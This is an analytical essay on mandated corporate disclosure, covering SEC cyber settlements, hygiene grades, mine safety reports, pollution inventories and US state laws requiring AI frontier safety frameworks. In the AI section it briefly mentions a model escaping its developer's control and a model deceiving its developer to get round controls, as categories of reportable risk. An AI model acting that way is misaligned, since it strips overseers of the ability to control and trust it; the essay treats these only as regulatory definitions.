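Besides sending letters asking companies to improve their disclosures, regulators can penalize them for what they have already published. In October 2024, the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies over their cybersecurity disclosures. All four had suffered intrusions linked to SolarWinds, which makes the network management software Orion. Hackers had hidden malicious code in Orion updates and used it to enter SolarWinds customers' systems.

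The SEC's announcement, which the blogger Dissent (2024) reprinted in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, sets out the penalties and findings:

| Company | Penalty | What it published | What it knew, according to the SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | A description of cyber incidents as hypothetical | Intruders had broken in twice and taken gigabytes of data |
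| Avaya | $1 million | A statement that an intruder had accessed a "limited number" of emails | The intruder had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | A generic description of intrusions and their risks | An intruder had entered its systems |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | An account of the attack that left out important details | What kind of code the intruder had taken, and how many encrypted credentials it had accessed |

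The SEC said each company had acted negligently, and it also charged Unisys with poor disclosure controls. The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Avaya and Mimecast had described real incidents but, in the SEC's view, understated them. The charges against Unisys and Check Point concerned their risk factors. Holland & Knight's *Undeterred by the SolarWinds Storm* (2024) points out that the SEC alleged those statements were generic and misled investors by omission, not that any were materially false.

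Check Point's case comes closest to a penalty for boilerplate, but the charge still depended on the intrusion, without which the same words would not have misled anyone. The SEC was punishing a half-truth, as private investors had tried to do in their suits against Facebook and Alphabet. The same charge would not have applied to a company with equally generic text and no known incident.

Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the settlements. They accused the majority of judging the companies with hindsight and argued that the omitted details weren't material. They also warned that companies would fill their risk disclosures with immaterial events to avoid being second-guessed. That warning was plausible, because companies had readily over-reported incidents under Item 1.05 earlier that year.

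A lawyer who reads the settlements will probably compare her company's warnings with its incident record before each filing. If she finds an intrusion, she can describe it or use the stock phrase that the company "has experienced" intrusions. Because the companies settled, no court decided how much more they should have said.

### The SolarWinds ruling

A court had rejected a similar argument three months earlier. The SEC had sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging among other things that the company's risk factors were too generic given the security problems it knew about. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed that claim. He found that the risk factors clearly warned investors that hackers might get in and do serious damage, and that SolarWinds did not have to list its particular weaknesses or revise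 the warning after two customers reported suspicious activity in 2020.

The judge also thought that very specific warnings could help attackers and could mislead investors about risks the company described in less detail. Drafters can now quote a federal court to support leaving details out.

Perkins Coie's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* reports that, of the other claims, the judge dismissed those about the company's press releases and similar publicity from before the attack. He considered the statements puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. He let the SEC proceed with its claims about the Security Statement, the page on the company's website that contained the specific statements about passwords and access controls.

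The publicity was too vague to support the SEC's case, which went forward only on statements the SEC could compare with the company's internal records. This is a sensible way to police lying, but it also means that a company can reduce its legal risk by publishing nothing definite.

The SEC's case against SolarWinds and Timothy Brown never reached trial. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025), the two sides announced a settlement in principle on 2 July 2025 but never completed it. On 20 November the SEC permanently dropped its remaining claims. The only condition was that SolarWinds and Brown give up any claims against the government over the lawsuit. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as discretionary and says it does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case.

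The SEC might have lost anyway. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* notes that SolarWinds wrote the Security Statement for customers, nearly a year before it sold shares to the public, and that Brown did not draft it. The dismissal did not settle whether the statement misled investors.

Together, the settlements and the ruling give the lawyer at the drinks company fairly consistent reasons to warn strongly but generally about cyberattacks, mention past incidents, and remove any definite claim about passwords that she can't prove. Removing the claim helps readers if it was false, but if it was true and hard to document, they lose one of the few facts they had.

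### Critical audit matters

An auditor can look at internal records that SEC staff rarely see, without waiting for a breach or a lawsuit. She could check whether the drinks company enforces its password rules. But if the company claims only that it "regularly reviews" its security, minutes of one short meeting a year may be enough to confirm it. An auditor can find false claims by checking what the company chose to disclose, but she can fault uninformative ones only if she works from a standard that requires particular facts.

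Auditors also publish text that can become generic. For decades, American companies that passed their audits received nearly identical auditor's reports. Since 2019, auditors of the largest listed companies have also had to describe critical audit matters, a requirement extended to most other listed companies at the end of 2020. A matter is critical if it relates to material accounts or disclosures, the auditor had to raise it with the board's audit committee, and it called for especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. The auditor must explain why each matter qualified and how the audit dealt with it.

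Suppose the drinks company has bought a brand of lemonade, and its auditor writes:

> We identified the value of the brand as a critical audit matter because it depends on management's assumptions about future sales, and testing those assumptions required a high degree of judgement.

Any auditor of a company that owns a purchased brand could write that. A more useful report would state that the valuation assumes sales growth of 8% a year, that growth has averaged 3%, and that a slightly lower assumption would wipe out the year's profit. The auditor knows this, but she wants to keep her client and could be sued herself. Under the auditing standard, she also generally isn't expected to publish facts the company has kept private.

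Burke and colleagues (2023) found little sign that investors responded to critical audit matters in the United States. In Britain, auditors have described the main risks in their audits since 2013. Lennox and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result there and found that companies had already disclosed most of those risks elsewhere.

These results show that making a well-informed expert write prose doesn't guarantee that readers will learn anything new. They don't prove that auditors' descriptions have become standardised, because even a specific account of a risk won't move the share price if investors already know about it. Burke and colleagues also found that companies rewrote the financial-statement notes that their auditors had singled out. Managers apparently take more care over a passage when they know the auditor will direct readers to it.

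### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits with numerical results. Since July 2023, it has applied to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the tool each year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the law the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

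The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, using figures that an employer can't easily make vague. If the tool recommends 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses 80% as a rule-of-thumb minimum, so 60% would suggest a problem.

An employer can more easily decide that the law doesn't apply. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that the duties arise only when a tool plays the predominant role in a decision, so employers can treat themselves as exempt if human managers play that role. If software ranks 500 applicants for a warehouse job at the drinks company and a manager interviews the top 20, the company could say that the manager makes the decision, although the software has in effect rejected the other 480. An applicant who visits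 the company's website would then find no audit and no explanation.

For *Null Compliance*, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, they found 14 audit reports (5%) and 12 notices to applicants (4%) among the 267 employers that had jobs open in the city at the time.

An employer without an audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may use no such tool, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether after the law took effect, even though nobody was enforcing it. Those employers have no audit because they changed their conduct, in a way that some of the law's supporters might welcome.

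Most of the published audits showed results within the federal rule of thumb. These results may not be representative of hiring tools in general, because employers with bad results have the strongest reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to them. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116, and describe extensive difficulties in locating them, archiving them and extracting the figures.

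The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, later examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In his December 2025 report, he called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) says that his auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, whereas the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The auditors had not proved that these were violations, but the gap is too wide to be explained by a few borderline cases.

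The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed no use of AI and posted no audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, reprinted on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It didn't know which employers used the tools, so it couldn't easily tell when a disclosure or audit was missing, which is normally the easiest defect to detect. Complaints could not solve this problem, since applicants often don't know that software has screened them. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently and did little proactive enforcement. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

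Better enforcement will help less if employers can still exempt themselves without telling anyone. The city could require every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses software to screen applicants, and to explain why if it thinks the law doesn't apply. The drinks company would then have to write that its manager makes the decision. An inspector could ask for the records of the 480 rejected applicants and check whether the manager had looked at any of them. Fisher Phillips describes bills in the state legislature that would instead close the exemption and let applicants sue employers and the developers and vendors of the tools. Applicants would still need to find out that an employer had used such a tool.

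## Disclosures that readers acted on

Researchers have claimed that disclosures change how businesses behave when people can easily act on them. A diner who sees a C for hygiene in a restaurant window can eat next door, whereas a job applicant in New York can rarely use a published bias audit, because she seldom knows that software screened her. Three of the best-known examples of such easily used disclosures involve restaurants, mines and factories that release toxic chemicals.

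### Two accounts of mandated disclosure

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed 18 policies that require organisations to publish information for a public purpose. It found that such policies frequently fail, often because the information is incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people it is meant for. According to the book, a policy succeeds when users include the information in a decision they already make, such as where to have dinner, and the discloser then notices that they are choosing differently and has a reason to respond. For example, if diners avoid restaurants with a C for hygiene, an owner who sees takings fall has a reason to clean the kitchen.

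*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) gives the example of calorie counts on menus, which are meant to influence both what diners order and what restaurants cook. Either step can fail. The Transparency Policy Project, which the three researchers run, lists obstacles including limited attention, companies that game the system and users who have no real choice.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think mandated disclosure is too fragile to rely on, because legislators have to choose the right facts, companies have to convey them properly, and readers have to notice, understand and use them. As an illustration, if each stage independently went well 60% of the time, all three would go well only about 22% of the time. Each new disclosure also competes for attention with all the others that people already ignore.

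Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) note in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that critics have called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure". Yet even these critics once described the evidence on Los Angeles's hygiene grades as an effective "emblem of simplification", though they later expressed doubts about it.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a card in the window with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but the card let customers see the result as they decided whether to go in.

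In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie combined inspection results, restaurant revenue from tax records, and hospital admissions. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue had no relation to changes in its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. They estimate that the cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%. The average score rose much more, from around 75 to 90 out of 100 between 1996 and 1998, so the cards were probably not the only cause.

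Higher scores might mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. To find out which, Jin and Leslie compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California. They used admissions for other digestive disorders as a second comparison, since a cleaner kitchen shouldn't affect those. The basic calculation was:

effect of grading = (change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

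Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurant grading had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Officials and commentators cited that figure in 61% of the debates over adopting grades that Ho and colleagues identified. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world introduced grades after Jin and Leslie's study came out.

Ho and colleagues had planned to measure the same outcome, hospital admissions for foodborne illness, in a trial of restaurant grading in Seattle, but found that admissions varied too much to reveal even a 20% effect. To see why Los Angeles had been different, they collected hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and reports of salmonella back to 1964. Shortly before grading began, southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused by contamination at a single large egg ranch. Cases then fell across the region. In 1998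 the reported rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

Northern California had escaped the outbreak, so it had no comparable fall. Comparing Los Angeles with the whole state therefore made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of grading. Ho and colleagues ran the original model as if the other southern counties had introduced grades in 1998 and found a fall of roughly a quarter, about the same as for Los Angeles.

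Ho and colleagues also found that the model wrongly assumed that foodborne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Once they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, the effect disappeared.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their original conclusion but accept that the decline is insignificant when they compare Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. That comparison is fairer because those counties went through the same outbreak. The insignificant result doesn't prove that grading had no effect on health. In an earlier version of their paper, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, Ho and colleagues say that sounder designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

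Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and scores. But without the fall in illness, Jin and Leslie lose their main evidence that kitchens became cleaner. Lenient grading could plausibly explain the higher scores. The Transparency Policy Project cites some evidence that inspectors have become more lenient over time, as well as work by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego.

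*Digitizing Disclosure* supports the claim that diners respond to hygiene scores. It describes an experiment in San Francisco in which the review site Yelp began to show restaurants' scores. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others, and by a further 9% when Yelp added an alert only on the pages of restaurants with poor scores. The city had produced the scores in both cases, so the further drop came from the alert's wording and placement. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one, which suggests that some of them improved their hygiene.

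### Mine safety records in financial reports

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Congress responded in that year's Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banking, by requiring companies that file with the SEC to report the safety records of their American mines. Their annual and quarterly reports must list serious safety citations, proposed fines and deaths. A company must also file a Form 8-K within four business days if an inspector orders miners out of an area because of imminent danger.

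The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, had been publishing all of this online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. The law therefore gives researchers a rare chance to separate the effect of making a fact public from the effect of putting it where more people will see it.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to report with 23,533 whose owners did not, from 2002 to 2013. After the law took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% in the first group relative to the second. Coal mines in the first group also produced about 7% less per hour worked, which added labour costs equal to roughly 0.9% of revenue. The published version, *The Real Effects of Mandated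 Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, reports effects in the same directions.

Like the restaurant inspectors, these inspectors might have become more lenient once their findings had larger consequences. Christensen and colleagues have better evidence against this than Jin and Leslie had. An inspector who wanted to spare a company would have downgraded serious citations to minor ones, but minor citations, which companies don't have to report, also fell. The injury figures include only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week, all of which are hard to hide.

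Public anger after the disaster might also have pushed listed companies to improve more than private ones. To test this, the researchers looked at a 2006 mine safety law, which also followed a fatal accident but applied to all mines, and found that listed and private companies had responded alike. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The National Law Review's *House Finance Committee Approves Legislation to Repeal Dodd-Frank Act Mine Safety Disclosure* (2017) notes that the mining agency stepped up enforcement after the disasters of that period, and the increase may not have affected both groups equally.

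It's less clear why the reports worked. Investors reacted a little. Share prices fell by an average of 0.4% in the two days after a company filed an 8-K about an imminent danger order, and by about 2% after its first such filing. Before the law, when the agency published these orders only on its website, prices hardly moved in response. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more when a company filed an 8-K. But most of the price results are only weakly significant, and 114 of the 151 companies never filed one of these 8-Ks.

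The reports also added to what was on the website by linking mines to their parent companies. The agency's records list the operator of the Bridger coal mines in Wyoming as the Bridger Coal Company. PacifiCorp owns two-thirds of that company, and Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate, owns PacifiCorp through an energy group. An investor would have had to trace that chain to connect the mines to Berkshire. Berkshire's annual report for 2014 lists the underground mine on one line of a table, with 47 serious citations, one imminent danger order and $219,000 in proposed fines.

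Senior managers also have to certify the reports that contain these tables. Some may have improved safety because they saw their own company's record every quarter or were ashamed of it, even if no investor sold a share. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how much these motives mattered. The study shows that moving public information into these reports can change conduct, but not whether the change came through investors or managers.

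### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since 1986, American law has required many industrial plants to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, which covers more than 21,000 sites. Supporters expected companies to cut pollution to avoid bad publicity.

Reported releases fell 30% from 2001 to 2010, according to an EPA figure cited in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution*. But that figure has no comparison group, and some of the decline could have come from other environmental rules, factory closures or the recession that began in 2007.

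Some of the reported reductions in emissions may also not have been real. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured, and found that large reported drops did not always match similar falls in the measured concentrations.

Most plants estimate what leaves their chimneys rather than measuring it, often with decades-old formulas for the average emissions of a process. The news organisation ProPublica found how wrong these estimates can be when it investigated a Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon. Boeing reported that the factory released 1,954 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2016, up from 164 the year before, and 5,556 pounds in 2017. Some of these compounds cause cancer. But Boeing had counted nearly all the chromium in the materials it bought,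 including what ended up on its planes or in its filters. It had told Oregon's own regulator, which checks companies' calculations, that the factory released about half a pound of the carcinogenic form in 2016.

The false figures went uncorrected for four years. The EPA says in *TRI Data Quality* that its staff call the plants that report the largest changes. They contacted Boeing, which told them the data were accurate. None of the 39 people ProPublica interviewed, including workers at the factory, had heard of the apparent surge in pollution. If Boeing's neighbours had been using the inventory, somebody would probably have complained.

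ProPublica then contacted the 200 plants that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 companies that answered, 29% said their reports contained errors. The rate for the whole inventory may be lower, because these plants had the most alarming figures, which are more likely than average to be mistakes. Companies are also more willing to correct an overstatement than an understatement. The EPA rarely penalises either kind of error, because it almost always fines only companies that fail to report at all. In 2019 the agency's inspector general warned that the published data on sewage treatment plants were inaccurate, according to infoDOCKET's *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert* (2019).

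The inventory eventually prompted people to act, after journalists reworked it. ProPublica used the reported quantities to map estimated cancer risk. More than a thousand people living in or near the places it highlighted contacted the newsroom, and some circulated petitions or applied for grants to monitor the air. Residents can act more easily on a map that shows their children's school in a danger zone than on "5,556 pounds of chromium compounds", partly because the reporting form combines the carcinogenic kind with a much less dangerous one.

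### How well each account fits

| | Hygiene grades | Mine safety records | Toxics Release Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who records the facts | County inspectors | Mostly federal inspectors | The company, usually by estimate |
| Unit | A letter grade | Citations, orders, fines and deaths | Pounds of each chemical |
| Reader's decision | Where to eat | Whether to hold the shares | Rarely a routine one |
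| Main result | 5% more revenue for an A than a B | 11% fewer citations, 13% fewer injuries | 30% lower reported releases over nine years |
| Main doubt | Whether kitchens became cleaner | Whether investors or managers caused it | Whether pollution fell, and why |

The restaurant results fit Fung, Graham and Weil's first step well because diners were already deciding where to eat. The second step is now in doubt. Counting Los Angeles as independent support for their account would also be circular, because they used it to build the account. Ho and colleagues say that *Full Disclosure* relies only on the Los Angeles evidence when it presents restaurant grading as the model of a successful policy.

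Mine safety is a better test, and it only partly fits their account. Investors did react to a record they had apparently overlooked on a government website. But injuries fell more than such small price movements would suggest, so managers may have responded to the prospect of being seen, or just to seeing the numbers. If so, a disclosure can work before any reader has acted on it, though managers would still need to believe that somebody might.

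The same case is the hardest for Ben-Shahar and Schneider to explain. They write mostly about borrowers and patients, whereas a mining company's shareholders include professionals who follow its filings anyway, and a few of them can move the share price on behalf of everyone else. Yet the same records were on a website for ten years with little response from the market, which supports their view that publishing a fact achieves little by itself.

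Ben-Shahar and Schneider are also right about much of the Toxics Release Inventory. Companies supplied poor figures, the agency seldom corrected them, and few residents read them. But their general claim goes too far if it means that no mandate can work. These cases don't show how often mandates succeed, because researchers and campaigners chose them as apparent successes. *Full Disclosure*, which covered a wider range, found many failures.

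### What narrative disclosures lack

Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades were useful because inspectors who didn't work for the restaurants graded them all on the same scale. If the county had instead made each restaurant post a paragraph about its approach to hygiene, nearly all of them would have written something like "We maintain the highest standards of cleanliness," and diners would have learned nothing from it.

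Mine owners also have little control over what goes in their tables. The SEC's rule requires them to report each mine separately under the identification number that inspectors use, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, so anyone can check an entry against the government's records. Companies must include every reportable citation, however small its effect on the business, so their lawyers cannot omit any as immaterial.

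Most narrative disclosures that start as boilerplate or become it have none of these features. Item 1C is the company's own account and has no fixed unit, and investors showed no measurable response to it. Shoppers who read a modern slavery statement have a choice to make, but the statement rarely gives them a fact they can compare with another company's. Emissions figures have a unit, but companies usually calculate them themselves, as they do for the Toxics Release Inventory, so the figures need an outside check.

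It seems to matter a great deal that disclosures reach readers who can act on them, because in both Los Angeles and the mines the facts existed for years before anyone showed them to such readers. The evidence that it matters who records the facts is weaker. The inventory is the only one of the three cases that relies on companies' own figures, and its reported improvements are the hardest to believe, but it also differs from the other two in many other ways.

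Inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and find many small violations, so a company's record changes often enough for readers to follow. But disasters are too rare to show whether the new reports made another disaster like Upper Big Branch less likely. Christensen and colleagues cite a count of five in American mines from 2000 to 2014. A mine could have a good record on everyday injuries and still be at risk of an explosion.

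## What AI safety frameworks must say and what they do say

A frontier safety framework is much more like a restaurant's paragraph about its own cleanliness than the letter grade in its window, because the developer writes it and there is no agreed unit for measuring a model's safety. Three American states have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish frameworks, and developers can use a voluntary European code with similar contents to comply with EU law. The laws and the code all list topics to cover but leave most of the content to the developer. The state laws also require developers to follow their frameworks, while section 54 and Item 1C have no such requirement.

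### Ten topics in three state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. As California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out, the framework duty falls on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches:

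- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased models from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
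- making sure that staff carry out these processes
- managing the risks of its own internal use of its models, including a model getting round its supervision

New York and Illinois adopted the same list almost word for word. New York's governor signed the first version of the state's law in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Its framework duty starts on 1 January 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

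All three laws cover catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A framework can therefore comply without mentioning fraud, bias or a cyberattack that costs $200 million. California's separate rule on training data, AB 2013, covers far more companies because it applies to any generative AI system released since 2022 and offered to Californians. The system's developer must post documentation about the data used to train it.

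### What counts as describing an approach

Suppose a developer has to cover the second topic, capability thresholds. It could write either of these invented passages:

> We define capability thresholds in line with emerging best practice and assess our models against them at appropriate points in development.

> Before each release, 60 biology students try to plan an assigned laboratory task, half of them with our model and half with a search engine. If the group using our model succeeds at least twice as often, we withhold the model until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying and failing to bypass our safeguards.

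Both probably comply with the California law, because each describes how the developer approaches thresholds, though the first would suit any developer.

A developer could also write that it does not use outside assessors. SB 53 requires it to describe its approach to using them, and a statement that it uses none arguably meets that requirement. Like a British company's admission that it took no steps against slavery, the statement would embarrass the developer but give readers definite information.

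The California Legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, so "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. The law standardises the ten topics a framework must cover, but it doesn't require a number, a named test or a date for any of them, so developers' answers need not be standardised or objective.

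New York's wording is stricter. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. A developer would struggle to defend the first passage as detailed. But the Act doesn't define "in detail", and a long account of committees and review meetings might satisfy it without mentioning any tests.

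In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services could settle the question, because it can write rules to implement the Act and may consider requiring developers to publish more. SB 53 contains no comparable power, though California's Department of Technology can recommend each year that legislators update who and what the law covers.

New York's two extra words could matter beyond the state. Morrison Foerster advises developers to start their Illinois preparations from the material they wrote for California and New York, and most will presumably publish one framework for all three states. If New York enforces its requirement for detail, readers everywhere will see that detail. Otherwise, developers have little legal reason to go beyond what California accepts.

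### Reports at each release

The three laws also require a transparency report whenever a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Developers can include it in a system card or model card, which many already publish with their models.

Any developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, must disclose its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps they took under the framework.

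The most exact requirements thus concern facts that nobody would dispute, such as the release date. For the results of a risk assessment, the developer only has to provide a summary and can choose how much to put in it. The developer could write only "The model did not reach our threshold," without reporting whether the students with the model succeeded 1.1 or 1.9 times as often as the others.

Even so, readers can check a framework against a release report, which investors can't do with Item 1C. If a company promises in its framework to get 200 hours of outside testing before each release, but mentions no outside testers in the report, anyone who reads both can see the contradiction. A promise of outside testing only "where appropriate" can't be checked this way, because a report without outside testers wouldn't contradict it.

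Illinois requires the large developers' summaries to be machine-readable. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says this is meant to help people verify claims about models. The format should make it easier to compare many reports, but it won't make a vague summary easier to verify.

Much of the information that could show whether a framework works goes only to officials. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents. California requires a report within 15 days of discovery, while New York and Illinois require one within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe an incident has occurred. All three states exempt these summaries and reports from their public records laws and will publish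 only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

California's legislators justified keeping the reports secret by saying that their release could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That concern is reasonable while an incident is under way, but weaker a year later, when the developer has fixed the problem and the public still can't connect the incident to a particular company's framework.

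The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a model as a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt, although its framework has to describe how it prevents such thefts.

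### Redactions

A developer may redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Labeled redactions are better than the arrangement for Item 1C, where a company that fears attackers writes less. If a black bar has the note "score above which we would withhold the model, removed for public safety", readers know that the developer has such a score, and an official could ask to see it. Readers of "we assess our models at appropriate points" can't tell whether a score exists.

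But the developer can avoid having to explain a redaction and keep the unredacted text by writing a general sentence with nothing to redact. The redaction rule therefore has most effect where another rule already requires detail, as New York's does. A developer there couldn't cite secrecy as a reason for writing in general terms, because it could write the detail and then redact it with an explanation.

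### Penalties for breaking a promise

All three states can penalise a large developer for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or comply with its own framework, and for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, so developers don't face the private suits that encourage listed companies to mention every conceivable risk.

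A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue minimum, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The total could be higher if a court treated each release under a broken framework as a separate violation, but the laws don't specify how to count violations. A developer might well worry more about the embarrassment of a public lawsuit over safety than about the money.

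The duty to comply is the most promising feature of these laws because it gives a framework's commitments legal force, but it also gives the developer's lawyer a reason to remove them. If a developer commits to 200 hours of outside testing and the testers stop at 150, it has broken its framework. It would run little risk of that if it committed only to assessing its models "at appropriate points". The SolarWinds ruling gave companies' lawyers the same incentive.

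The laws give a developer that makes a false statement a defence if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. They provide no such defence for a developer that breaks its own framework, although the size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. On paper, an honest developer that accidentally misses an ambitious target is therefore more exposed than one that made a reasonable mistake in describing its safeguards.

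Developers also have reasons to be precise. Customers, employees and governments may prefer a developer that makes specific commitments, and an attorney general might choose not to sue one that narrowly misses them. With penalties this small, a large developer could also decide that a reputation for precision is worth the risk. Under the laws themselves, though, developers have more to gain from cautious drafting than from precision.

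Employees can help an attorney general find breaches. California and Illinois protect staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. New York City's inspectors had no such source when they looked for employers that used hiring software without an audit. Someone who knows that the testers stopped at 150 hours could report it, but that would reveal a broken promise only if the developer had made a definite one about testing time.

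### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of compliance, which begin in 2028. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030. According to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted version of SB 53 has no audit requirement.

Each year, the developer must hire a third-party auditor that has relevant technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and it can't make payment depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier text than the one the governor signed, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and lets the developer impose security measures such as a ban on taking copies. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations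 and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An auditor could easily check the promise of 200 hours of testing against invoices and logs. She could also find that the developer had applied its threshold to some models and not to others, which outsiders would never see. But if the framework promises only assessment at appropriate points, she might again need only the minutes of a meeting to issue a clean report. Readers might then trust vague frameworks more than they should because an auditor had approved them.

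The auditor must also describe the developer's internal controls in her own words, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety. This description could be the most revealing document that any of these laws produces. It could also become boilerplate, as auditors' descriptions of critical audit matters may have. Few firms will have the expertise to do these audits, each will want the developer to hire it again the next year, and all of them will be able to copy from the first published reports.

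### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts obligations on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, and following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to meet them. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter, reprinted online as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations, but warned that the Act's computing threshold, 10²⁵ operations, might soon capture hundreds of models.

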